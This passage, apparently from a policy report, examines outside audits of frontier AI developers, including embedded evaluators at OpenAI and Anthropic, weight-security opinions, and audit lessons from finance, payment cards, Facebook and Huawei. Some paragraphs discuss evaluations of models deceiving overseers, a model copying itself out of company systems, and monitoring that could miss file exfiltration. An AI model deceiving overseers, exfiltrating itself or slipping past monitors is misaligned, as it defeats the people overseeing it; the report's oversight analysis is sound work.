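The rule on conversations is stricter. If an engineer told Apollo over lunch that the software monitoring an internal model was off for a weekend, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, perhaps from a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. There is a reasonable case for the rule because gossip is often wrong, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the information least likely to appear in documents.

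Transluce accepted a broader limit on what it can publish. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models, even if the worst behaviour turns up there. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the arrangement resembles a confidential full report with a shorter public one. Readers must rely on the committee to act on what they can't see. Transluce can also ask for more access during the six weeks, and it will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

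Critics focused on the reviewers' limited access. Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and selects the employees Apollo can speak with. If someone OpenAI has not selected approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack, and that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing" (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

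OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR ideally wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

This seems to be both an improvement on what OpenAI had before and a retreat from what Altman promised. Since the launch of GPT-4, the company has let outside groups test early versions of its models. OpenAI lists tests of GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Those tests measure what a model can do, while the new assessors will also see how OpenAI trains and monitors its models, and they can at least tell the public where the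 company stopped them. None of the four assessors had published a report under the agreements by late November, so nobody yet knows how OpenAI will use its right to ask for redactions.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic made the same promise first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded outside evaluators in his September essay calling on the industry to slow down, and committed Anthropic to having them whatever its rivals did. McCandlish wrote that the work on METR's November assessment began well before that commitment and is separate from it. In his post of 5 November, he didn't name any evaluators or give a starting date, but he promised a report in the following weeks with the company's own analysis of its speed, and new steps to strengthen its safety and security practices. Because the report would be Anthropic's own account, it could not replace an outside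 review.

In practice, Anthropic has given an outside group more access than OpenAI had given by November, but OpenAI has published more about who its embedded assessors are and when they start. Comparing the two companies on the pledge itself will make sense only once both have assessors at work.

### Has anyone published an opinion on weight security?

None of the reviews above is an independent opinion on whether thieves could copy a developer's weights, and the SOC 3 reports and ISO certificates are not substitutes for one. There is no clear sign that any frontier developer has published such an opinion, though a company may hold one privately or have published one that attracted little notice.

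METR came closest to assessing security in its review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report. One of the eight dangers the report considered was that the model might copy itself out of the company's systems and operate on its own. METR agreed with Anthropic that this added little to the risk of catastrophe, and had no significant complaints about the reasoning or evidence. But much of the case rested on the model's goals and abilities. A foreign intelligence service has different goals and more skill, so METR's agreement is weak evidence about the risk of people stealing the model.

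Anthropic also argued that its security and monitoring would make it very difficult for the model to take ambitious harmful actions. METR agreed, but noted significant problems with the analysis behind the claim. A SOC 2 auditor would have tested whether the monitoring had worked over several months. METR instead assessed an argument that relied partly on the monitoring and concerned a misbehaving model rather than an outside attacker or a dishonest employee.

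The work on monitoring at OpenAI may overlap with weight security more than the other assessments do. If METR finds that a model could send large files out of the training cluster without setting off an alarm, a human intruder might be able to do the same. OpenAI could reasonably redact such a finding until it had fixed the problem.

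## How much can a short audit opinion tell the public?

If a frontier developer published a clean independent opinion on the security of its model weights, readers would still need to know how common poor security is among developers and how often the auditor misses it to judge how worried to be, and a short letter gives neither figure.

### What a clean opinion is worth

Every figure in this example is invented. Imagine 1,000 developers, 30% of which have inadequate security. An auditor examines them all and gives an adverse opinion to 70% of the developers with inadequate security and, wrongly, to 5% of those with adequate security. The rest receive clean opinions.

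The auditor faults 210 of the 300 developers with inadequate security and clears 90. It faults 35 of the 700 with adequate security and clears 665. Of the 755 developers that receive clean opinions, 90 have inadequate security, so the chance that a developer's security is inadequate after a clean opinion is 90/755, or 11.9%. Of the 245 that receive adverse opinions, 210 have inadequate security, so the chance after an adverse opinion is 85.7%.

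A more pessimistic reader might think that 60% of developers, or 600 of 1,000, have inadequate security. The same auditor would clear 180 of those 600 and 380 of the 400 adequate developers. The chance of inadequate security after a clean opinion would then be 180/560, or 32.1%, which is higher than the first reader's estimate before any audit.

If *p* is the starting share of inadequate developers, *d* the share of them that the auditor catches and *f* the share of adequate developers that the auditor wrongly faults, the chance of inadequate security after a clean opinion is

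p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

In the example, 30% of inadequate developers and 95% of adequate ones get a clean opinion. A clean opinion therefore multiplies the reader's odds that a developer's security is inadequate by 0.30/0.95, or a little under a third, whatever those odds were before. An adverse opinion multiplies them by 0.70/0.05, or 14.

The chance that security is inadequate despite a clean opinion depends heavily on the catch rate. The table shows this chance with the wrongly faulted share held at 5%.

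| Share of inadequate developers the auditor catches | Reader starts at 30% | Reader starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21.3% | 48.6% |
| 70% | 11.9% | 32.1% |
| 95% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

All three auditors could sign the same letter. Nobody has measured how often audits of weight security catch inadequate security, and doing so would be hard because a researcher would need a way other than an audit to know which developers had it.

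False alarms weaken an adverse opinion but hardly change the value of a clean one. If the auditor wrongly faulted 20% of adequate developers instead of 5%, the chance that a developer with a clean opinion has inadequate security would rise only from 11.9% to 13.8%, while the chance for a developer with an adverse opinion would drop from 85.7% to 60%.

The starting figure also depends on which attacker the reader has in mind. Someone worried about amateurs might start at 5%, and a clean opinion would lower that to 1.6%. Someone worried about a leading foreign intelligence service might start at 90% and would still be at 74% afterwards. Even that drop overstates how much the opinion helps, because it assumes that the auditor judges defences against a state as well as defences against amateurs, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the most capable attackers.

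The example also leaves out that a developer may be able to try several auditors, keep a bad opinion private, or fix what the auditor finds before the auditor signs anything. If all 245 faulted developers fixed the problems and then received clean opinions, every developer would have a clean opinion, so the letters would not help a customer choose between them. The audits would still have done a lot of good, because only 90 of the 1,000 developers would have inadequate security, down from 300.

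### Why opinions became pass or fail

Financial audits have long worked this way. British law has required registered companies to have an annual audit since 1900, and the New York Stock Exchange began requiring audit reports with standardised paragraphs in the 1930s. Standard wording helps readers who have seen many identical reports notice when one is different. It also protects auditors, who have less to defend in court if they sign a familiar sentence than if they write several pages of personal judgement. In the US, the SEC generally doesn't accept accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion, so listed companies have to settle disagreements with their auditors first, and almost every opinion that investors read is clean.

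Auditors may also have a financial reason to disclose little. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri found in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) that, in a class of markets, a certifier without competitors makes the most money by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose developers' security scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score, but customers know only the distribution, and they pay $1 for every point they expect a developer to have. The certifier announces a fee and what it will reveal.

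If the certifier publishes exact scores, only developers with good scores will pay. The most profitable fee is $25. Developers scoring above 50 buy the certificate, and customers infer that the rest score between 0 and 50, so they pay those developers $25 each. A developer scoring exactly 50 is indifferent, since it ends up with $25 whether or not it buys the certificate. The certifier earns $25 from half the developers, or $12.50 per developer on average.

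Now suppose the certifier charges $49 and reveals only that a developer has a certificate. Customers assume that a developer without one scores 0. If every developer buys a certificate, the average certified score is 50, so each gets $50 from customers and keeps $1 after the fee. A developer without a certificate would get nothing, so even the worst developer buys one. The certifier earns $49 per developer, nearly four times as much, and customers know no more about any developer than they did before.

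Developers with high scores lose most from this. One that scores 90 gets the same price as one that scores 10, so it would pay a rival certifier to publish its score. Once the best developers leave, the average score of those with the uninformative certificate falls, and the next best have a reason to leave too. Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure in this way.

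Security audits only partly fit the theory. Many accounting firms can sign a SOC 2 or SOC 3 report, so none of them is a monopolist. But the AICPA sets the form of the reports, which leaves firms little room to compete by telling the public more, so they compete on price, speed or reputation instead. Real customers also don't always assume the worst about a company without a certificate, and a certifier can charge much less when they don't.

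Lizzeri's model also treats quality as fixed, whereas a developer can improve its security by spending money on it. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when quality depends on a producer's effort, a certifier has to reveal information to give the producer a reason to make that effort. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) models this case and finds that a certifier raises quality, though not to the level it would reach if buyers could see everything. If developers at level 2 and level 4 on RAND's security scale would get the same clean letter, the letter gives the level 2 developer no commercial reason to pay for better defences.

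*Coarse Grades* argues that even a certifier that wants to inform the public rather than make a profit may do better with broad grades than exact ones, because companies of middling quality will then agree to be certified. The paper contrasts two US energy labels for household products. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, which is mandatory for large appliances, gives the exact energy use. The argument may well apply to AI developers too. As long as audits are voluntary, demanding detailed public results could leave the public with letters from only the two or three most confident companies.

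### Longer reports in financial audits

Many banks that failed or needed rescuing in the 2007–2009 financial crisis had recently received clean audit opinions, worded the same as those given to healthy companies. Investors complained that auditors had spent months inside each company and then published little besides boilerplate, and regulators began to ask auditors to publish more.

In 2013 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), became the first to require auditors to describe the risks of material misstatement and how they had applied materiality, according to *Is expanded auditor reporting meaningful?* Auditors set a threshold for materiality in advance, for example 5% of profit. *Auditor Materiality in Expanded Audit Reports* (2022) found that, of 58 audit regulators worldwide, only those in the UK and the Netherlands made auditors disclose this threshold.

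ISA 701, an international standard that applies to accounts from the end of 2016, introduced key audit matters. These are the issues the auditor judged most important in the audit. The auditor picks them from those already discussed with the company's board or audit committee (the directors who oversee the audit), then explains why each one was important and what the auditor did about it. Key audit matters don't change the opinion. Most large companies have at least one, and a company can have four and still receive a clean opinion.

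The US version, set out in AS 3101, took effect for the largest companies in 2019. AS 3101 is a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. Under the standard, a critical audit matter must relate to material accounts or disclosures and must have involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgement by the auditor. The PCAOB doesn't expect the auditor to reveal facts that the company has kept private, unless they are needed to explain why the matter was hard or how the audit dealt with it.

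### One real example

EY's audit of Meta's 2025 accounts contains a critical audit matter about Hyperion, an AI data centre project in Louisiana. Meta and its financial partners run the project through a separate venture, and the accounting question was whether Meta controls that venture. If it does, the venture's assets and debts belong on Meta's balance sheet, which would then show much more debt.

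Control of this kind depends on more than who owns the most shares. EY said the decisive judgement was who has the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's financial performance. The answer is in contracts the public can't read. In *What Makes a Critical Audit Matter Useful to Investors?*, Usvyatsky (2026) credits EY with describing its work on the question, including its review of the agreements and management's analysis.

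Usvyatsky, an accounting researcher, nominated this matter for an annual selection by investors who advise the PCAOB, and they chose it as one of the three most useful of 2025. She valued it because it concerned a judgement that investors couldn't easily check. She also noted that EY didn't explain how Meta and its partners divide the decisions or how that division might change in different circumstances. A reader therefore learns which question was hard and roughly what EY read, but not the facts that settled it.

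Someone reading about the security of model weights is in a very similar position. The evidence is confidential, the auditor has seen it, and the reader wants to know whether the auditor examined the right things. EY's paragraph gives the reader a fair idea of that without publishing any contracts. But it is one of the best examples available. The selection drew only 14 nominations from nine people, and Usvyatsky complains that many critical audit matters use generic language and repeat much the same procedures every year.

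### What investors learned

Researchers usually test whether a report contains news by looking at share prices and trading when it comes out. If investors learn something important, some of them should buy or sell. But prices move for many other reasons, so a good study needs a comparison group of companies that didn't get the longer report.

Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, found that the new reports had no significant effect on investors' reactions. They compared companies that adopted the new report with companies that did not, over the four years around the change. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the first group's share prices moved by an average of 2% around the report's release before the change and 3% after it. If the second group's also went from 2% to 3%, the new report probably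 wasn't the cause.

That result may mean that investors already knew about the risks. A company that has just bought a large competitor has usually been discussing the purchase for months, so the auditor's paragraph on it comes as no surprise. Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023), in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?*, found some support for this explanation and rejected two others. Investors did not seem to need more than a few days to digest the longer reports, because reactions over a longer period were no stronger. The auditors had not written about risks that didn't matter either, because the risks they named did bear on how investors valued the companies.

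The evidence on critical audit matters in the US looks similar. *The Disclosure and Consequences of US Critical Audit Matters* (Burke, Hoitash and colleagues, 2023) also compared changes over time between groups of companies, and found that disclosing these matters generally gave the market no new information. Investors did react negatively to matters they hadn't expected, according to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*. This supports Lennox and colleagues' explanation, since the auditor's paragraph seems to matter when investors haven't already heard about the problem.

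Longer letters on weight security may not be much more informative than longer financial audit reports, even though readers have fewer other sources. Listed companies publish hundreds of pages of accounts and answer analysts' questions every quarter, while a developer might publish a paragraph about its security. Smaller companies on the London Stock Exchange's Alternative Investment Market also publish relatively little, so their investors should have had more to gain from the auditor's disclosures. But *Consequences of the expanded audit report for small and high-risk companies* found only a marginal rise in trading around their annual reports after expanded audit reports became mandatory for them in 2017, and the finding was highly sensitive to how the researchers ran the test.

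What the auditors wrote may be part of the explanation. *Consequences of the Adoption of the Expanded Auditor's Report* (Liao, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2022) found evidence in Hong Kong for the complaint that expanded reports contain little that is specific to the company or relevant to its value. It concluded that auditors still had an "unrealized potential" to be useful. So a letter filled with general remarks won't be informative, even when the public has little other information.

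Readers may also misinterpret what auditors disclose. *Critical Audit Matters* (2022) studied the first large American companies to report these matters, from July 2019 to May 2020. Those with more extensive disclosures had significantly more volatile share prices, which the researchers took as a sign that investors wrongly saw them as riskier. The evidence that investors were wrong is fairly weak, because complicated companies have more difficult audits and might have more volatile shares anyway, and the period includes the market crash at the start of the pandemic. The worry is still reasonable, because a matter can take the auditor a lot of work even when the company did nothing wrong.

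### What managers and auditors did differently

Burke and colleagues did find that managers significantly changed the footnotes in their accounts that the critical audit matters referred to, apparently because they expected readers to look harder at them. Investors may have learned something from the better footnotes even if the auditor's paragraph added nothing, and a test of whether prices reacted to that paragraph would not detect this.

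The evidence on whether the audits or the accounts improved is mixed. Gutierrez and colleagues found no significant change in audit fees or audit quality in the UK. Reid and colleagues (2019) studied the same reform and found improvement. Companies' profits depended less on unusual accounting estimates, and fewer companies just met or just beat analysts' forecasts. Results that close to a forecast can be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures. Investors also responded more strongly to profit announcements, as one would expect if they trusted the numbers more. The study found no significant change in audit fees or in how long audits took.

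According to Arzandeh, Reid and colleagues attribute the improvement to extra effort by auditors and to the threat of disclosure. A finance director who knows that the auditor must publish a paragraph on a doubtful estimate may prefer to drop the estimate. That is plausible, but the UK also changed what audit committees had to report around the same time, so it's hard to say which reform caused the improvement. "Quality" in these studies is also an inference from patterns in reported profits, since nobody can directly observe how well an auditor worked.

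Directors seem to pay attention too. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs in 2025, and 90% said they discussed critical audit matters with their auditors, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. The chairs had some reason to sound diligent to a regulator, but the figure is high enough that the requirement has probably brought hard topics into the boardroom more often.

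An audit of weight security might work in the same way. If the head of security knows that the auditor will publish a paragraph on how researchers get access to unreleased models, the company may well tighten the access rules for its research cluster before the auditor arrives. That would benefit the public even if nobody outside the company understood the paragraph.

### Regulators reconsider

The American requirement still appears to be in force in late 2026, but the PCAOB has doubts about how well it works. In June it asked for public comment on its agenda, including a possible project to consider changing AS 3101 (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). The board wants to know why the average number of critical audit matters keeps falling and whether their content should improve. It would also look into a complaint that the definition excludes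 some of the hardest parts of an audit, even though investors might want to hear about them. A body representing finance executives encouraged the board to check whether the disclosures are useful for decisions at all (FEI Daily, *CCR Responds to the PCAOB's Request for Comment*). The board revised its agendas on 30 September in light of the comments.

Nobody knows yet why the number is falling. Auditors may have got better at leaving out trivial matters, or companies may have simplified their accounts to avoid a mention, and either would be good news. It would be less good if auditors were listing fewer matters to avoid arguments with clients.

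Audit reports on emerging growth companies, the US legal term for young companies with modest revenue, don't have to include critical audit matters. In May the SEC proposed lighter reporting duties for many more companies, but it would not extend this exemption to them, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC proposes sweeping reforms to public company filer status framework*. OpenAI and Anthropic have far too much revenue to qualify. If they sold shares to the public, their auditors would have to report critical audit matters about their accounts, but not about their security.

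In the UK, the FRC (2026) revised its rules in June because auditors' reports had grown longer and were often full of boilerplate. Complaints about boilerplate had led to the longer reports in the first place. *Make your audit report succinct*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, says the many pages of standard text can hide the few paragraphs that offer real insight. *Tell Me More* (2023) found that British reports had become easier to understand, but mostly in the first year of the longer format.

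The revised British standards remove some requirements and add two for companies that follow the UK Corporate Governance Code. Auditors will have to describe how the company's controls affected the audit and report any very serious control deficiencies they find. ICAEW, another accountants' body, warns in *Revised auditor reporting standards* that readers could misunderstand both disclosures. The rules apply to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so most companies' first reports under them will appear in early 2028.

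### Naming the hard parts of a security audit

An auditor of model weights could borrow the idea of key audit matters. Besides giving an opinion, the auditor would use the letter to name the two or three areas that were hardest to judge, explain why, and describe in general terms what they did about them.

The developer that requires a second employee to approve every copy of its largest model keeps a log of requests, but that log can't reveal a thief who copied the weights without making a request. The auditor might write: "The hardest question was whether anyone copied the weights outside the approval process. We compared the approval log with the storage system's own records for all six months." An outside expert would learn that the auditor had thought of the most obvious gap and had checked the whole period instead of forty requests. A thief would learn that two sets of records exist,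 which any competent thief would already assume. The passage doesn't name the software, give an alarm threshold or reveal whether the comparison found any problem that is still unfixed.

The boilerplate version of the same passage might read, "Access to sensitive assets was an area of focus because of its complexity. We evaluated the design of relevant controls and tested their effectiveness." This could be true of any developer in any year. Auditors would have good reasons to drift towards such wording, because it is quick to write and safe in court, and the developer's lawyers won't object to it. With so few frontier developers, each auditor could also see what the others had written and copy it.

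Specific details make audit letters less generic, but some of them help thieves. If the auditor says that it was hard to establish who can reach the weights on one research cluster, readers, including thieves, may suspect that the cluster is badly protected. A reader of a financial audit who wrongly assumes that something hard to audit is weak might sell some shares, but the same guess in a security audit could lead an intruder to the right machine. The auditor could avoid this by covering the same topics for every developer, so that nobody could infer anything from the choice of topic, but then the letters would look alike again.

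A rule like the one in ISA 701 might help. In extremely rare cases, it lets an auditor omit a key audit matter if the harm from publishing it would reasonably be expected to outweigh the public benefit. Security auditors would need to use such a rule more often than financial auditors. Readers then could not tell whether a letter listing two hard areas had omitted three others, unless the auditor said that something was missing, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's redacted reports.

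The new British rule on control deficiencies would be harder to apply to security audits. Investors can use the news that a company's invoicing controls have failed, but few criminals can. News of a failed login system could help attackers, so a security auditor would have to withhold it until the developer had repaired the system, then report it in the next letter. The audit agreement would need to prevent the developer from deleting the finding before then.

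The easiest idea to carry over may be Britain's rule, which hardly any other country has, that auditors must disclose their materiality threshold. For the approval rule, the threshold would be the number of missing approvals at which the auditor would qualify the opinion. If the letter stated that the auditor tested 40 requests, found 2 without a second approval and would have qualified the opinion at 4, readers could judge how strict the audit was and get some idea of how much inadequate security it would miss. Those three numbers would be of almost no use to a thief, and the auditor would have to work them out afresh every year.

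## How have confidential security assessments in other industries turned out?

Financial auditors work with accounts, which contain little that would help an attacker. Security and privacy assessors in three other fields have seen material that could help an attacker or embarrass the company, while outsiders received only a summary. They assessed companies that handle payment cards, Facebook under orders from an American regulator, and the Chinese equipment maker Huawei in Britain. The most damning public reports were the British ones on Huawei, which paid for the work itself.

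### Payment cards

Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks require companies that handle card numbers to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). At the largest companies, an outside assessor examines the systems and writes a full report, the Report on Compliance. The company and the assessor then sign a short form, the Attestation of Compliance, which the company can show to banks and business partners. In *What are the accepted PCI documents?*, the payment processor Adyen tells its customers to send only the attestation, because the full report describes their internal infrastructure and processes.

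Some companies put the attestation online. ATPCO's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Attestation of Compliance for Report on Compliance* (2025) says the company receives airline ticketing information, some of which contains card details. It names the database that holds the card data and the system that manages the encryption keys, which is more technical detail than a typical SOC 3 report contains. Publishing these names shows customers where the card data is, but it also shows attackers which products to study. Companies can black out sensitive parts before sharing the form. The PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, also suggests a confidentiality agreement when the sensitive details matter to the customer.

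In April 2008 an assessor found that Heartland Payment Systems, the sixth-largest American payment processor, complied with the standard. In January 2009 Heartland disclosed a potentially massive breach. A Heartland spokesperson told Digital Transactions that the assessor was Trustwave, a Chicago security firm.

Visa removed Heartland from its published list of service providers that comply with the standard. According to Electronic Payments International, Heartland could keep processing payments under strict conditions, and would be on probation for two years after it passed a new assessment. SC Media reported in *Heartland again PCI compliant* that it soon passed one. Heartland also agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that issued Visa cards, according to Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement*.

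Visa did not accept that the standard or the assessments had failed. It maintained that no breached company had been found to be compliant at the time of its breach, a claim that Dissent (2009), in *Pointer*, suggested might be "a little revisionist history". At a Visa security summit, an executive named Richey said the Heartland case did not make her question the industry's tools. *Visa security summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland* also reports Visa's view that passing an assessment is only a first step.

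Visa's claim may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the standard works. Suppose a standard has 200 requirements, and a company meets each one on 99.5% of days, independently of the others. On a given day, the chance that it meets all 200 is about 37% (0.995^200 ≈ 0.37). An investigator would therefore find a failure at most such companies, whether or not they had been breached. The claim also doesn't show whether a breached company fell out of compliance after its assessment or the assessor missed an existing problem.

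Trustwave also assessed the retailer Target, and told the company that it was compliant two months before thieves stole 40 million card numbers in late 2013. Days after the breach, Target hired security experts at Verizon to look for weaknesses. According to their confidential findings, which KrebsOnSecurity (2015) obtained, an intruder inside the network could have gained complete control of every cash register in every store. Verizon's team looked for routes an attacker could take, while a compliance assessor checks a list of requirements, so both could have done their jobs and still reached very different conclusions. Target told investors that it expected investigators to find it non-compliant, since they almost always do after a breach.

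Two card-issuing banks sued Target and Trustwave, then dropped the case about a week later without giving a reason, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*. A lawyer told Digital Transactions that the banks had no claim because Trustwave owed a duty only to its client. Trustwave was still the largest firm in the business at the time, five years after the Heartland breach.

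Many companies that passed an assessment have presumably never had a serious breach. Visa and Mastercard kept their lists of merchants and assessors secret, so outsiders could not work out how often each assessor's clients had serious breaches. Those rates would have been a rough indication of how often assessors miss inadequate security.

### Facebook and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer protection law. When it settles with a company, it often makes the company hire an outside assessor for years afterwards. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, explains in an abstract that appears in Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments* that fines were too small to matter to the largest companies. France fined Google €150,000 in 2014, for example, but a fine would have needed to reach nine figures to change behaviour.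 Consumer agencies generally lacked the authority and the political will to impose fines that large, so they monitored companies instead.

In 2012 Facebook agreed to an order that required it to run a privacy programme and have an outside assessor examine the programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC did the assessments and gave a favourable opinion for the two years to February 2017.

In late 2015, with more than a year of that period left, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained its users' data. *FOIA Cases*, a page by the privacy group EPIC, lists the collection dates as 2014–2016 and the number of people affected as up to 87 million. MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 data audit said Facebook's practices were A-OK* (2018) noted that it was not publicly known whether Facebook had told PwC.

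The public did not see PwC's opinion until April 2018, after the scandal had become front-page news. EPIC (2018) got a redacted copy from the FTC through a freedom of information request. So the FTC already had a favourable report covering a period when one of its own orders may have been broken, and the report had given it no warning.

In its redacted *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), PwC explains that it used "Company-specific" criteria to examine management's assertion that Facebook had a comprehensive privacy programme. Facebook therefore supplied both the claim and much of the standard for judging it. For the previous assessment, covering the two years to February 2015, PwC described its methods as inquiry, observation and inspection. These are ordinary audit methods, but an accountant who uses them to check the controls Facebook chose may never ask what an outside app developer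 did with the data.

In MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*, a congressional staff member gave the example of an assessor who would check whether new employees attended a training session, but not whether they then followed the rules. Alec Muffett, a security expert, made a similar point about Google, which was under a similar order. Gizmodo quoted him comparing the process to a company designing its own high-jump bar and jumping over it, with the certifier confirming only that the jump took place.

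Two years before the scandal, Hoofnagle (2016) warned in *IEEE Security & Privacy* that accountants use "assessment" for something less intense than an audit, and that the FTC's version fell short of what was needed to hold companies to their promises. He is right that the word misleads people, but it may not have been the main problem in Facebook's case. PwC carried out an examination, the more demanding kind of attestation, and gave a positive opinion. A more thorough examination against the same criteria might still have missed Cambridge Analytica.

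Megan Gray, a lawyer at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, focused her own critique on the criteria and the reliance on management. According to IAPP's *New white paper explores FTC privacy audits*, she urged the FTC to reject vague reporting on matters that companies selected themselves.

PwC's next assessment of Facebook, in 2019, was much less favourable. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* quotes EPIC's president, who thought PwC had backed away from its earlier view. The assessor, the client and the order were the same as in 2017. Facebook's practices may have got worse, but it seems more likely that PwC looked harder or judged more strictly once the case had drawn wide public attention.

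The FTC changed its approach too. David Vladeck, a former FTC official, told MLex that, given what the agency now knew, "we probably would write them differently". In 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion settlement with Facebook, well above Hoofnagle's nine figures. Hoofnagle and two other law professors note in an article reproduced by Dissent (2019), *The FTC Can Rise to the Privacy Challenge*, that some critics still called the package a drop in the bucket. The new order, which took effect in 2020, bars the assessor from relying primarily on management's assertions, requires independent testing, and lets the FTC approve or remove the assessor. According to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, it also names ten areas that the privacy programme must address, creates an independent committee of the board, and requires Mark Zuckerberg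 to certify compliance personally every quarter.

The consulting firm Protiviti did the first assessment under the new order. Its *Facebook Assessment Report Executive Summary* (2021) went to Facebook's chief privacy officer, with a copy to the new board committee. Protiviti praised the company's investment in privacy but also reported gaps and weaknesses, which is more than the public had learned from PwC's 2017 opinion. The published version was still hard to evaluate. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* quotes a passage in which the number of documents Protiviti reviewed is blacked out, followed by several missing paragraphs on what those documents were. Publishing the number probably would not have helped an attacker.

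### Huawei in Britain

Huawei won a contract in 2005 to supply equipment for the network of BT, Britain's largest telecoms company. Officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but did not tell ministers until 2006, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). The Security Service had advised that the Chinese state might in theory exploit weaknesses in the equipment to spy on BT's network. Huawei denied having direct links to the Chinese government or military.

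In 2010 Huawei and the British government set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Its staff had access to Huawei's source code, tested products, and reported weaknesses to telecoms companies, Huawei's engineers and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. By the end of 2018 the centre had 38 staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

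Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and agreed its budget every year. In 2013 the parliamentary committee called this "self-policing", in a passage quoted by Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*, and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff instead. The government disagreed. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by the UK's National Security Adviser, argued that outsiders would struggle to get full access because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, and that taxpayers could face liabilities if GCHQ stood between Huawei and its customers.

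The government added safeguards instead:

- GCHQ took the lead in appointing the centre's senior staff.
- An Oversight Board, with a GCHQ chair and a Huawei deputy chair, reviewed the centre's work every year. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if the members disagreed.
- The NCSC decided which products were relevant to national security and approved the centre's programme of work.
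- The government paid for a yearly audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters, which the accounting firm Ernst & Young carried out.

These safeguards had limits. The chair and deputy chair had to agree on the auditor, so Huawei had a say in the choice. Ernst & Young did not assess the quality of the technical work or whether the overall arrangement was a good one. Its findings were mostly minor, such as Huawei's late delivery of six of nine hardware requests in 2020. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) treated a contractual matter as more serious. It had in practice restricted the NCSC's freedom to choose products that year, and the board insisted that no contract should do so.

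The HCSEC Oversight Board advised in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) that the centre's work had sufficiently mitigated any risks to national security. In 2018 the board reduced this to "limited assurance", and in 2019 it refused to give more than that. By "limited assurance" the board meant that extensive testing had left it with little confidence, which is different from the term's meaning in accounting.

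The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* gives the reasons in unusual detail. One concerned OpenSSL, a widely used piece of encryption software that needs regular updates. The centre compared two versions of Huawei's software for 4G base stations. The earlier one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, in four versions. The later one had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. The centre also found that about 11% of calls to functions that copy data in memory used unsafe variants, against Huawei's own coding rules.

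An expert can judge Huawei's engineering from these figures. They show an attacker where to start looking, but not which of the ten vulnerabilities are present or how to reach them. The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the telecoms companies in 2018. The board published only the approximate total and the general types, and did not need a confidential annex. Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called the board's report the most detailed public account of security concerns about Huawei's products by any government so far.

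A hostile state can obtain a base station and take it apart at leisure, so the board revealed little that such a state could not find out on its own. Publishing the same level of detail about a system that stores model weights would be riskier.

Even with full access to Huawei's source code, the centre could not confirm that this code had produced the software running in British networks, because Huawei's build process was too disorderly to repeat reliably. An auditor of model weights could face the same difficulty, since a developer might show it well-run systems other than the ones that hold the weights.

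Huawei promised $2 billion over five years to transform its engineering. The board welcomed the money but noted that it was only an initial budget for activities Huawei had not yet specified. It also rejected Huawei's plan for fixing the base station software. The NCSC did not believe that the defects resulted from Chinese state interference, which had been Parliament's main worry.

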